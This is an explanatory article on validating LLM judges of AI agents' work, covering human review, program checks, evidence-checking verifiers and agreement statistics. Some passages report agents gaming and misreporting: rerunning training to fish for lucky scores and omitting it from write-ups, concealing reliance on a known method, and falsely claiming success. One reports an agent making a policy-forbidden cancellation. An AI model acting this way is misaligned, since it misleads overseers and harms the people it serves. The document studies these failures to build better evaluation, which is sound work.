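METR's study used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects. A problem counts as fixed if the agent's code change passes the tests. Project maintainers reviewed 296 agent-written changes, nearly all of which had passed, and decided whether they would accept each one into their project.

To measure how strict or inconsistent the maintainers were, METR also had them review 47 changes written by people that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34% became a score of 50%. After this adjustment, maintainers would still have rejected about half of the agents' changes that passed the tests. Some of the rejected changes had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke other parts of the code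 or didn't solve the original problem.

The comparison with human changes makes this result much more convincing than a raw rejection rate would be. But it included only 47 human changes, so the maintainers' true acceptance rate for human work could plausibly be from about 54% to 80%, and METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty. The agents also had only one attempt, while human developers usually revise their work after a review. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current agents may do better.

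Kirgis and colleagues asked experts to judge much less defined work. They took the research questions from two unpublished AI papers and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 of model credits. The agents had to write papers good enough for a leading conference. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers.

The agents sent their drafts to several AI reviewing tools. One, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited this in their final reports. The human experts gave the finished papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. One agent had tried a few signals inside a model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could, which the expert called "a huge leap".

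This is a good argument against relying on the most favourable judge, but a weaker one against LLM judges in general. The other AI reviewers were much less positive, and the agents' own reviewing subagent never recommended acceptance. The AI reviews also raised many of the experts' main objections, but mixed them with minor complaints, and the agents treated major and minor points as similarly important. Since both papers were bad, the study can't show whether these reviewers recognised poor work or would have rejected any paper.

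The human reviews also have two limits, which Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge. The experts knew that AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Expertise and blinding can conflict, because the people who know a question best may also have the strongest views on how to answer it.

### How reviewers go wrong

Reviewers can easily miss details in long records. A typical trajectory in Rosset and colleagues' logs had 47 screenshots. In one case, an agent reported that a model had improved a score by 6.2%, although the abstract it had just opened gave 2.8%. A reviewer who checks that the agent found the right paper and reads its confident summary could easily overlook the error.

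People can also stop checking when the work looks good. The annotator who had been too generous about the Brooklyn maps made a similar mistake with a search for the cheapest certified used Porsche 911. The agent had set all the right filters and sorted the cars by price, so the annotator trusted its choice, even though a cheaper car was visible in the results. In another task, the agent listed the services at several UPS locations. They sounded like normal UPS services, but none of them appeared in the screenshots. The annotator had relied on background knowledge instead of evidence. Experts are particularly at risk of doing this because they have so much background knowledge.

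Real approvals can be just as unreliable. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 changes that coding agents had written to make software faster and that maintainers had accepted. Nine of them brought no significant improvement or made the software slower. Of the 30 changes, 28 came with tests, but in 17 cases those tests also passed on the old, slow code, so they couldn't show any improvement. A maintainer's approval is therefore not evidence that anyone measured the result.

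Sometimes the reviewer can't see the decisive evidence. Cui and colleagues note that people struggle to judge computer tasks from screenshots when success depends on a hidden setting or file. Lù and colleagues gave their annotators access to the websites themselves for such cases. The company's reviewers need both a market report and the filings it cites.

Reviewers are likely to tire when reviews take this long. At 109 minutes per report, a reviewer can finish about four a day, and may give the fourth less attention than the first. Each reviewer should receive the reports in a different random order, so that the same report doesn't come last for everyone. The company can also return a few reports to the same reviewer some weeks later to see whether the verdict changes. METR paid its maintainers a bonus if their peers rated their reviews highly.

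Tired reviewers may also ask a language model for help. The label is then at least partly the model's verdict, although it is recorded as human. If both reviewers use the same model, their agreement will probably rise, and a judge built on that model will appear to match people very well. The company can't detect this problem from kappa. It should state in its instructions whether reviewers may use a model and for what. It can also ask them to name the page or table they based each verdict on, which makes it harder to submit a verdict without opening the sources.

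### Keeping disagreement in the record

Some disagreements arise because one reviewer made a mistake, such as overlooking a table in a filing, and the other can settle the dispute by pointing to the table. Reviewers can also disagree when neither has made a mistake, for example about whether a report covers regulation in enough detail. Forcing a "pass" or "fail" in that case would hide the fact that the company has to decide how much its clients want to read about regulation.

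Scores preserve more information than pass/fail labels. METR's maintainers also estimated how close each change was to being acceptable. The human-written changes averaged about 90%, and about 85% of them scored at least 80%, although the maintainers accepted only 68%. Many of the rejected changes evidently needed only a little more work, but a pass/fail label would not distinguish them from code that solved nothing.

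Converting scores to pass or fail with a cut-off can add disagreement. Rosset and colleagues' annotators scored the agents' process from 0 to 1, and their scores differed by 0.21 on average. When the researchers counted scores of 0.8 or higher as a pass, the annotators agreed on 68.9% of trajectories, with a kappa of 0.36. Two reviewers who gave scores of 0.78 and 0.82 almost agreed, but their labels were opposite.

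Another option is to combine several people's scores. *More than a Judge* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work in which six software-testing experts rated bug reports. The experts were only moderately consistent with each other, so the researchers used their average score as the reference. Averaging reduces the effect of one careless or unusually strict person. But three scores of 3 have the same average as scores of 1, 3 and 5, so the individual scores are worth keeping.

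Reviewers should also be able to say how confident they are, or that they can't tell. METR asked for confidence on a scale from 1 to 10. If a reviewer answers "can't tell" because evidence is missing, the team can provide the missing document rather than collect another guess. Asking for a reason should discourage reviewers from answering "can't tell" to avoid a difficult report.

The company could keep a record like this for each report, here with invented details:

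```json
{
  "report": 117,
  "criteria_version": "1.2",
  "reviewer_a": {"verdict": "pass", "confidence": 6},
  "reviewer_b": {"verdict": "fail", "confidence": 9},
  "final_label": "fail",
  "reason": "The report gives the filing's 2024 sales figure as the figure for 2025."
}
```

If the reviewers still disagree after checking the evidence, they can give the report a final label of "disputed". The company can then present the judge's results with and without the disputed reports. If the judge does well only without them, it may still be useful for clear cases, but people will have to decide the others.

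## Building an LLM judge that checks the evidence

The company now has human verdicts on 200 market reports, so it can build an LLM judge and compare the judge's verdicts with the human ones. It first has to decide which parts of a report need a language model to check them. A program can check the sales figures and will give the same answer every time. The company needs the judge to check whether the report's explanation for falling prices follows from the article it cites, because that depends on what the article means.

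### Program checks and their limits

*OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on 120 tasks in desktop software such as browsers and spreadsheets. An AI agent had written program checks that read each application's internal state, for instance by opening a saved document or querying a settings database. Tasks in the benchmark average about seven checks, and an agent must pass all of a task's checks to complete it.

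The program checks matched the human verdict on 113 tasks (94%), and an LLM judge with the same checklist matched it on 95 (79%). The judge looked at screenshots of the steps it considered relevant. Because it couldn't open the files or databases, it missed errors that barely show on screen, such as two values typed into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighbouring cells.

On individual checklist items, the gap was much smaller, 97.3% against 92.2%. Small error rates add up when a task needs about seven correct answers. If its mistakes were independent, a judge that was right on 92.2% of items would get all seven right on only 57% of tasks. The judge did better than that, probably because its mistakes cluster in difficult tasks and because a missed error doesn't matter when the task has already failed on another item.

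The comparison somewhat favors the program checks, because Wei and colleagues had already repaired them. Before the repairs, the checks agreed with people 85.2% of the time, only about six points more than the judge did. To find the faults, they ran 450 simple tasks and compared the checks' verdicts with those of an LLM evaluator. The two disagreed on 159 tasks, and the program check was at fault in 76. The repair procedure fixed 68 of those. An LLM judge can evidently help debug program checks even when it is too inaccurate to replace them.

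The researchers also left out 17 tasks that code couldn't fully check. For example, code can usually confirm that a diagram contains an arrow but may not be able to tell whether the arrow visibly connects the right two boxes.

Program checks can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, published in February 2026, describes an audit of the 27.6% of that benchmark's 500 coding problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. According to The Decoder, which wrongly applied the 59.4% to all 500 problems, some tests required a particular implementation and others checked functions that the task never described. For example, if a task asks for code that sorts customers and the hidden test calls `sort_customers`, a correct function named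 `order_customers` will fail.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as the replacement. In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken as well. Tests can also be too lenient. METR found that project maintainers rejected many changes that had passed the tests.

Many products need both methods. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) scores code changes on a weighted rubric, and a change that fails any "blocking" criterion gets zero, however well it does on the rest. The company could use the same arrangement for its market reports:

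| Criterion | Checked by | If the report fails |
|---|---|---|
| Every sales figure matches the cited filing | Program check | Score of 0 |
| Every explanation of a trend follows from its cited source | LLM judge | Score of 0 |
| The report covers the regulations the client asked about | LLM judge | Loses up to 4 points |
| The summary states the main findings | LLM judge | Loses up to 2 points |

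Without the blocking criteria, a well-organised report could make up for a false sales figure.

### Why the agent's own account isn't enough

An agent's summary of its work can mislead even if every sentence in it is true. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI. Two models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a method for training language models. Epoch AI compared their methods with a human-designed one from a recent paper that neither model had seen. Fable 5's method brought no improvement, and Sol's achieved 15% of the human method's gain after the researchers adjusted for its slower training.

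The write-ups gave a much better impression. When the agents struggled to make progress, they reran nearly identical training runs so that random variation would make a useless method look better. If a method does nothing and its scores vary randomly, the best of ten runs will on average score about 1.5 standard deviations above a typical run. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out.

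The write-ups also described the methods in detail, even though the methods had little effect. They barely acknowledged the existing work the methods were based on. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model that had probably seen the human paper in training, scored higher but did not mention the paper's method, SDPO, although its logs showed that it had searched the code for "SDPO".

A judge that saw only these write-ups would have had little reason to doubt them, but the logs showed the reruns and the search. This was one research task, and Owen and Bye are unsure how much the agents were cheating and how much they were confused, but the judge needs the logs in either case.

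But logs also contain the agent's claims, so the judge needs a rule for telling claims from evidence. In *VeriCUA*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) built a judge for computer-use agents with such a rule. It treats a saved file, a database record or a screenshot taken after an action as evidence of the result. It treats the agent's statement that it has finished, or a screenshot from before the action, as only a claim. The judge can use claims to decide where to look, but it can't mark a requirement as met based on claims alone.

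In one test, the user asked for one video, but the agent recorded three clips and reported success. VeriCUA checked the phone's media library and failed the run, while two other automatic evaluators passed it. Across three test environments, VeriCUA rejected about 80% of such false reports of success. For the market report, the judge likewise needs to check the figures against the filing, because the writer agent's note that "all figures have been checked" is only a claim.

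Sometimes the evidence lies outside the trajectory. You et al. give the example of a drug dose that has to match current prescribing information. A judge without access to that information may reject a correct answer because it is new. But looking for evidence doesn't always improve the verdict. You et al. compared five agentic judges on three benchmarks that mostly measure preferences and found uneven gains. Questions of preference probably depend less often on a missing fact.

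### The Universal Verifier step by step

Microsoft's Universal Verifier, which Rosset and colleagues built for web tasks, is a detailed example of a judge that checks evidence. It makes about 65 model calls for a typical trajectory. In one example, a user asks an agent to find the best men's face wash according to *GQ* or *Men's Health* and buy it on Amazon. The verifier then works roughly as follows:

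1. It writes a rubric from the user's request, before seeing anything the agent did. Here the criteria are to identify the face wash, find it on Amazon, and take the purchase as far as the agent may go without further permission.
2. It scores the rubric a first time using only the agent's text record of its actions.
3. It rates how relevant each screenshot is to each criterion. The magazine pages rate highly for the first criterion and the Amazon pages for the others.
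4. It picks the most relevant screenshots for each criterion, for instance the top five, and notes what they show.
5. It compares the rubric's assumptions with the screenshots, in case the product is out of stock or doesn't exist.
6. It scores the rubric again using the screenshots, which override the agent's account wherever the two conflict. The agent in this example lost a point for copying the brand name "Cardon" as "Caron".
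7. It searches for side effects that nobody asked for. In another task, the user only wanted to compare shipping costs for a car part, and the agent put the part in the shopping cart.
8. It gives a process score and a separate pass/fail verdict on the outcome, then sorts any failures by type.

An early version wrote the rubric and scored the agent's work against it in a single call, and the model produced lenient criteria that it could see the agent had met. The company should therefore have its rubric written from the client's request before the judge reads the report.

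Matching screenshots to criteria helps the judge find decisive evidence in the middle of the sequence, which it can miss if it reads only the last few screenshots and may overlook if it reads them all at once. For a market report, the judge could match each claim with the most relevant source passages instead of reading 40,000 tokens of source text at once.

The process score is

process score = points earned ÷ points available

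and counts only the criteria that apply. One user wanted the price of a window seat on a direct AirAsia flight, or to be told if there was no flight. The price was worth 4 points, but only if a flight existed. It did, and the agent earned 1 of the 4, for a total of 10 out of 13. If there had been no flight, the verifier would have removed the 4 points from the total and the agent would have scored 9 out of 9.

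The outcome verdict is stricter than the process score. An agent blocked by a login wall can fail the outcome without losing any process points, and an agent that causes an unwanted side effect nearly always fails the outcome but loses only part of its process score.

### Invented criteria and cascading errors

Rosset and colleagues attribute roughly half of the verifier's improvement during development to better rubrics. Models that write rubrics often add requirements the user never stated. One user asked an agent to find a live music event on Eventbrite and then find songs by the performers on Spotify. An early rubric also required ticket information, a link to the event and links to Spotify, and the agent failed with 5 points out of 9. A better rubric dropped those three requirements, so the same work earned 5 points out of 6. This raised the score from 0.56 to 0.83, above the pass mark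 of 0.8.

The company could easily run into this problem if it asks a model to write a rubric for a market report. The model may well list a five-year forecast as a requirement, because many market reports have one, even if the client asked only about current sales.

Errors cascade when an agent loses points on several criteria for one mistake. In one task, an agent had to list the members of NSYNC and Backstreet Boys and find the net worth of the one with the longest last name. It chose Timberlake, though Kirkpatrick is longer. If the rubric then required Kirkpatrick's net worth, the agent would lose points twice for the same mistake. The Universal Verifier deducted points for the wrong choice, but judged the search for the net worth by whether it made sense given that choice. The outcome is still a failure because the user gets the wrong singer's net worth.

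In a team of agents, this helps show which one made the mistake. In Singh and Pawar's Boeing example, the report as a whole would still fail, but the researcher would lose points for the false cost figure while the analyst would keep the points for correct arithmetic.

A criterion also has to test exactly what the user asked about. For instance, the number of people who work remotely is different from the number of remote jobs advertised.

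Sun and colleagues write their rubric later, after VeriCUA has looked at the application. Otherwise, they argue, the rubric may rely on files or buttons that don't exist. If the task is to save a note, VeriCUA first finds where the application stores its notes. The rubric still requires only that the note was saved, and the folder is just a place to look. This seems sensible when the judge inspects a live machine. But when VeriCUA judges a recording, the material it looks at first includes the agent's own steps, so the rubric could again be shaped by what the agent did.

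### How accurate the Universal Verifier was

Rosset and colleagues compared the verifier's outcome verdicts with human labels on two sets of trajectories:

| Labelled set | Cohen's kappa | False passes, as a share of work people failed | False fails, as a share of work people passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 trajectories, labelled by Microsoft | 0.64 | 1% | 32% |
| 106 trajectories, labelled by contractors | 0.58 | 8% | 31% |

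The verifier rarely passed bad work, but it failed almost a third of the good work. It is therefore better suited to a company that mainly wants to avoid passing bad work than to someone measuring how often an agent succeeds.

Both rows probably make the verifier look better than it would on new work. Its developer tuned it on the first set, over 32 experiments in three weeks. For the second set, the contractors gave these labels after seeing the verifier's verdicts. Against their earlier, blind labels, the verifier's kappa was only 0.39, and it rejected 62% of the good work. The contractors' blind agreement with each other was much higher, at 0.57, so the paper's claim that the verifier agrees with people about as well as they agree with each other doesn't hold for independent labels.

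The 8% false-pass rate in the second row also makes the verifier look more reliable than it is. The published figures imply that only about 17 of the 106 trajectories were good. The verifier passed about 12 of those and about 7 of the 89 bad ones, so nearly four in ten of its passes were false. When most of the work is bad, even a low false-pass rate can mean that much of the accepted work is bad.

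### Better model or better design

The researchers also tested two older judges, WebVoyager's and WebJudge, first with their original models and then with GPT-5.2, the Universal Verifier's model. The table shows outcome verdicts on the 140 trajectories, including separate runs of the Universal Verifier with weaker models:

| Judge | Model | Kappa | Bad work passed | Good work failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
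| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 0.31 | 45% | 24% |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 0.43 | 10% | 44% |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 0.44 | 22% | 33% |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 0.33 | 7% | 57% |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-4o | 0.53 | 36% | 12% |
| Universal Verifier | o4-mini | 0.59 | 15% | 25% |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 0.64 | 1% | 32% |

With the stronger model, the older judges passed far less bad work but failed far more good work. WebVoyager's kappa rose modestly and WebJudge's fell. The likely reason is that the evidence given to the judges didn't change. WebVoyager's judge gets a large batch of screenshots without the full record of the agent's actions, WebJudge isn't given the agent's final answer, and neither has a rubric. A more careful model can fail good work when it lacks the evidence to confirm that the agent succeeded.

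Rosset and colleagues' results suggest that the verifier's advantage comes from both its design and its model, although they conclude that it comes from the design alone. When both judges used GPT-4o, the new design raised kappa from 0.31 to 0.53 but still passed 36% of the bad work. That rate fell to almost zero only when the new design was combined with the better model.

Sun and colleagues found a similar pattern on a difficult set of 284 recordings. Replacing Gemini 3 Flash with the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro changed the accuracy of two simpler judges by less than a percentage point, while VeriCUA's rose from 70.4% to 73.1%. But a third simpler judge, which makes a single call, improved from 57.0% with Gemini 3 Flash to 69.7% with Claude Opus 4.8. Before building a pipeline of 65 calls, the company should test how well one call to a strong current model does.

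### Can an AI agent design the judge?

The Universal Verifier has about 3,000 lines of code and 2,000 lines of prompts, so its developers tested whether an AI agent could do the development work. They deleted the prompts, kept the code, and gave Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 4.6, the general design principles. Claude Code had to raise kappa without making the verifier approve more bad work, and the system automatically undid any change that broke this rule. A second agent checked that Claude Code wasn't copying test cases into the prompts.

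In about a day, the agent reached a kappa of about 0.55, compared with about 0.7 for the human expert's best version. Getting that far so quickly is impressive, though the agent started from the expert's code and principles. It mostly made small changes, such as adjusting a threshold to fix one bad verdict. The human expert noticed that the verifier kept failing agents over trivial points and wrote a general rule to separate minor problems from serious failures.

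When the agent started from the expert's finished prompts, it kept four of its ten changes and improved the prompts slightly. One of these was to ask whether a reasonable user would find the output useful, which worked better than telling the judge to be reasonable about minor issues. Another change gave the outcome step the rubric score as a guide.

It is hard to know how much of this improvement was real. Kappa varied between 0.64 and 0.71 across runs with identical prompts, and a repeat test showed that one of the agent's best results had been lucky. Anyone who tunes a judge by keeping the best-scoring version can mistake luck for improvement, as Fable 5 did with its reruns. The company should run each version several times and keep some of its 200 labelled reports out of the tuning.

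### Judges that may abstain

Some work can't be judged from the available evidence, so a judge that must answer "pass" or "fail" has to guess. VeriCUA can abstain instead. On a live machine, it marks a requirement as met after one solid piece of evidence, such as a saved file, and as unmet after two separate checks contradict it. It passes the work if all the essential requirements are met and fails it if any of them is unmet. If neither applies, or if repeated runs reach opposite verdicts, it abstains.

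Sun and colleagues tested it on phone apps (AndroidWorld), desktop software (OSWorld) and scientific software (ScienceBoard). They compared it with a simple judge that saw only the final screenshot and always gave a verdict:

| Environment | Share VeriCUA decided | Accuracy on decided work | Accuracy with abstentions counted as fails | Accuracy of the simple judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | 82% | 95.1% | 90.5% | 78.4% |
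| OSWorld | 78% | 88.7% | 79.5% | 73.4% |
| ScienceBoard | 70% | 91.6% | 86.4% | 71.6% |

VeriCUA's accuracy on the work it decided isn't comparable with the simple judge's accuracy, because VeriCUA skipped the cases that were hardest for it. A judge could reach 100% by deciding only the easiest report and abstaining on the other 199, so the accuracy figure means little without the share of work decided.

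Counting abstentions as fails makes the comparison fairer, but it rewards abstention when most of the work is bad. On AndroidWorld, the judge decided 82% of cases and was right on 95.1% of those, which accounts for about 78 of its 90.5 percentage points of accuracy. The remaining 12 or so come from abstentions on work that had failed. On ScienceBoard, the agent completed 23.7% of its tasks, so a judge that marked every task as failed without checking would be 76.3% accurate, better than the simple judge.

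The rate of false passes is more informative here, because a judge that lowered it to zero by abstaining on everything would also pass no good work. VeriCUA passed between 5% and 14% of the failed work in the three environments, while the simple judge passed 15% to 28%. Compared with the simple judge, VeriCUA passed slightly less of the good work on OSWorld, about the same share on ScienceBoard and considerably more on AndroidWorld.

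Better access to evidence reduces the need to abstain. When VeriCUA could only check the screen on AndroidWorld, it decided 45% of cases. When it could also read files and databases, it decided 82%. It made three false passes in each setup. In one case, the agent had put items in a playback queue in the right order, but only the app's database showed this. VeriCUA passed the work, while both rival evaluators failed it.

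Some of VeriCUA's apparent mistakes were errors in the reference labels, which came from the benchmarks' own program checks. On OSWorld, VeriCUA had 28 false passes, but Sun and colleagues estimate that the benchmark had wrongly failed about 18 of those runs. Without them, the false-pass rate would fall from 13.9% to roughly 5%. Sun and colleagues also had a model from a different family re-judge 81 recordings on which VeriCUA contradicted the reference label. Its verdict matched VeriCUA's in 51 cases, matched the reference in 20 and was inconclusive in 10. People would need to confirm these verdicts before anyone relied on them, but such disagreements are a good place to look for mistakes in a reference set.

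The company could send abstentions to its human reviewers. At AndroidWorld's rate, that would be about 900 out of 5,000 reports. It could also run the judge several times and keep the verdict if the runs that didn't abstain agree. It should not count an abstention as a vote to fail. Majority voting that did so wrongly rejected about 20 successful agent runs in a set of AndroidWorld cases chosen partly because they were hard to judge, while the agreement rule wrongly rejected only 2.

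When VeriCUA judges recordings, it has less to explore, and it falls back on a quick first judgment when it has no more evidence to check. On 1,019 human-labelled recordings, it used well over 300,000 tokens per recording but was barely more accurate than a single call to the same model (87.2% versus 87.0%). On the hardest 284, however, it was 13 percentage points more accurate. A judge that gathers evidence is therefore most useful for difficult cases and for work where it can open a source that the recording doesn't show, such as the filing behind a sales figure.

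## Measuring how far the judge agrees with people

The company can now compare its judge's verdicts with its reviewers' verdicts. Suppose it tuned the judge on other reports, so that all 200 labelled reports are available for the test. With invented numbers, the result might look like this:

| | People pass | People fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 105 | 35 | 140 |
| Judge fails | 5 | 55 | 60 |
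| Total | 110 | 90 | 200 |

The judge and the reviewers gave the same verdict on 160 reports, so their raw agreement is 80%. However, the judge passed 70% of the reports and people passed only 55%, so the judge's verdicts alone would make the agents look much better than they are. There are 35 false passes and only 5 false fails, so the mistakes don't cancel out. The company could not have told from the raw agreement alone that the 70% was too high, but it can later correct that figure using its human-labelled sample.

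Two evaluators with these pass rates who decided at random would both pass 38.5% of the reports (0.70 × 0.55) and both fail 13.5% (0.30 × 0.45), so they would agree on 52%. Correcting for that gives Cohen's kappa:

κ = (0.80 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.58

Kappa treats both kinds of mistake alike. If the 35 and the 5 in the table changed places, kappa would still be 0.58, although the judge would now be too strict instead of too lenient. The company therefore needs the error rates as well, and it has to say what each one is a share of:

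| Mistake | Share of all reports | Share of one human verdict | Share of one judge verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 false passes | 17.5% | 39% of the 90 reports people failed | 25% of the 140 reports the judge passed |
| 5 false fails | 2.5% | 5% of the 110 reports people passed | 8% of the 60 reports the judge failed |

Precision is 75% here (105 of the 140 reports the judge passed). It matters most to a client who receives only reports the judge has passed, because one in four of those is bad. For a developer choosing between two judges, the 39% is more useful, because precision also depends on what share of all the reports were good.

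The sample size limits the precision of all these figures. With 200 reports, the true raw agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 74% to 85%, and kappa from about 0.47 to 0.70. The false-pass rate is less certain because only the 90 bad reports provide evidence about it, and it could plausibly be anywhere from 29% to 49%. If only 20 reports had been bad and the judge had passed 8 of them, the range would be 22% to 61%. A company whose agents rarely write bad reports may need to look for extra ones to measure how often its judge misses them.

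### How the mix of good and bad work changes the figures

*Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends a statistic called Youden's J for comparing judges:

J = share of good work passed + share of bad work failed − 1

For the company's judge, J is 0.955 + 0.611 − 1 ≈ 0.57. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge that passes everything or fails everything scores 0. Each share is calculated from only good work or only bad work, so J doesn't change with the mix of good and bad work as long as the judge's error rates stay the same.

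Suppose the company used the same judge, with the same error rates, on much better or much worse reports:

| Reports that people would pass | Raw agreement | Precision | Kappa | J | Agreement of a rule that passes everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 92% | 96% | 0.56 | 0.57 | 90% |
| 55% | 80% | 75% | 0.58 | 0.57 | 55% |
| 10% | 65% | 21% | 0.22 | 0.57 | 10% |

The judge is equally good at telling good reports from bad ones in all three rows, but its raw agreement varies from 65% to 92%. In the top row, the judge reaches 92%, but a rule that passed every report would reach 90%. In the bottom row, a rule that failed every report would also reach 90%, far more than the judge. The company should therefore always compare its judge with these two rules.

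Real judges show a similar gap between raw agreement and kappa. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges with about 541,000 judgments. On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot questions, every judge's kappa was 33 to 41 percentage points below its raw agreement. Some judges moved up to 14 places in the ranking between benchmarks, so a judge that does well on chat answers could be a poor choice for market reports.

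If the judge gives scores instead of pass/fail verdicts, researchers often report a correlation, which measures whether the judge gives higher scores to the work that people score higher. Correlation doesn't show whether the judge is consistently too lenient. A judge that adds 20 points to every human score would have a correlation of 1 and still pass too much work at any fixed cut-off, so the company also needs the average difference between the judge's scores and the human ones. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) reports both for two small, old judge models that scored answers from 0 to 100. One scored the answers 23 points higher than people on average, and its correlation with the human scores was only 0.28. When it scored the same answer three times, it gave the same score 97% of the time.

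### A judge that passed forbidden changes

Im found a similar contrast between consistency and agreement in the work of agents. He used tau2-bench, a benchmark in which an agent talks to a simulated customer, consults a database and may change its records if a written policy allows it. He ran 50 airline tasks and 40 retail tasks repeatedly, with two agent models and several sets of safeguards, producing 2,160 conversations.

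The benchmark has an answer key, so a program can compare the final database with the correct one. A company with real customers usually has no such key and may have an LLM judge read the conversation instead. Im tested whether the judge was a good substitute for the program. His judge, GPT-4.1 mini, received the conversation and the record of tool calls, but not the answer key or the policy.

The judge gave the same verdict twice on 98.2% of the conversations, but it matched the benchmark's scoring on only 56.2%. It passed 929 of the 1,007 conversations that the benchmark failed, and Im's counts imply that it passed about 96% of all conversations. A judge that passes nearly everything will almost always repeat its verdicts, so the 98.2% is weak evidence of quality. Passing every conversation would have matched the benchmark on 53.4%, and the judge's kappa against the benchmark works out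 to about 0.07.

In one conversation, a customer asked an airline agent to cancel a reservation that the policy didn't allow anyone to cancel. The agent cancelled it anyway, the conversation ended politely, and the judge passed it.

The benchmark's answer key could also have been wrong, so Im compared all the evaluators with the human labels on 120 conversations. He chose conversations with different patterns of disagreement between the evaluators, then weighted the results to represent all 2,160. The judge agreed with people 58.4% of the time on whether the agent had handled the customer's request correctly, and would have agreed 56.8% of the time if it had simply passed every conversation.

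Im gives the judge's false-pass rate as 39.9%. This is a share of all conversations, not just the bad ones, because his figures for agreement, false passes and false fails add up to 100%. People failed only about 43% of the conversations, so the judge passed roughly 92% of the ones people failed.

The next table converts Im's error rates in this way. The last column covers 11 conversations in which the agent changed the database when the task called for no change, and people confirmed that the change was wrong.

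| Evaluator | Agreement with people | Share of bad work passed | Share of good work failed | Forbidden changes passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule that passes everything | 57% | 100% | 0% | 11 of 11 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 58% | 92% | 3% | 11 of 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74% | 30% | 23% | 6 of 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 58% | 0% | 74% | 0 of 11 |
| Simple program check | 77% | 50% | 3% | 0 of 11 |
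| Benchmark's own scoring | 82% | 16% | 20% | 0 of 11 |

GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy both agree with people 58% of the time, but GPT-4.1 mini passes almost everything, while GPT-5.6 Sol fails most of the good work. Among the 55 conversations that people considered correct in every respect, GPT-5.6 Sol failed 11 without the policy and 40 with it. The policy made it stricter without making it better at telling good work from bad. It may have failed agents whenever the conversation didn't clearly confirm a step of the policy.

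GPT-4.1 mini passed all 11 forbidden changes even when given the policy, so missing information can't be the whole explanation. Im had also shortened long conversations for this judge, but it still passed 10 of the 11 when given the full text.

The simple program check makes no model call and needs only one line of logic. It fails a conversation if the agent changed the database when the task called for no change, or changed nothing when the task called for a change. It caught all 11 forbidden changes, but it could not have missed any, because Im counted a change as forbidden only if the task called for no change, and the check fails every such conversation. Its low rate of false fails is better evidence that it is useful.

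The check also doesn't test whether a change was the right one. If a customer asks for a flight on Tuesday and the agent books Wednesday, the check passes the work because a booking was due and the agent made one. People found 53 conversations in which the agent made the wrong decision about changing the database. The check caught 24 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol, without the policy, caught 34. The difference in their overall agreement with people was not statistically significant. Using both would make sense, although Im didn't test a combination.

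Overall agreement can hide a rare but serious failure. If 2% of market reports contain an invented source and the judge misses every one, its agreement with people falls by only two percentage points. Im's result is based on only 11 cases, so GPT-5.6 Sol's true miss rate for forbidden changes could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 79%. The company could plant invented sources in 50 good reports and measure separately how many the judge catches.

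### How reliable Im's reference labels are

The human labels limit the conclusions we can draw about these judges, because Im was one of the two annotators and the other was a colleague. His main results also held when he used only the labels the two had independently agreed on, but annotators from outside their company would have been more convincing.

The annotators' kappa was 0.69 on whether the agent had handled the request, 0.48 on whether it had made the right decision about changing the database, and 0.31 on whether it had followed the policy. On the policy question, none of the automatic evaluators did better than a rule that called every conversation compliant, which agreed with people 68.8% of the time. Because the annotators' labels on this question were so uncertain, it is hard to know whether the problem was the evaluators or the question itself.

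The policy labels also show how kappa can mislead. After the annotators clarified the policy criterion and relabelled the conversations, their raw agreement rose from 65.0% to 74.2%, but kappa fell slightly, from 0.32 to 0.31. Both now considered more conversations compliant, so the agreement expected by chance rose from about 49% to 63% and cancelled out the improvement.

Im therefore also reported a statistic called Gwet's AC₁. It has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement as

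pₑ = 2π(1 − π)

where π is the average share of conversations that the two annotators marked as compliant. This estimate falls as the labels become more one-sided, while kappa's estimate rises. AC₁ went up from 0.32 to 0.60. Neither statistic is simply the correct one, because they make different assumptions about how people guess. When they differ this much, readers need to see the full table of verdicts.

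### Studies with almost perfect agreement

In other studies, judges have agreed with people almost all the time. *SkillForgeBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 842 professional tasks with detailed procedures to follow, such as checking a paper's references. An agentic judge running on GPT-5.5 inspected the files and the trajectory, then decided whether each criterion was met.

The judge matched the human verdict on about 96% of 941 such decisions, with a kappa of 0.90 to 0.91. The decisions covered Claude Opus 4.8's work on 50 tasks. The judge's verdicts differed from people's 3.4% to 3.6% of the time, about as often as they differed from its own in a repeat run (3.3%).

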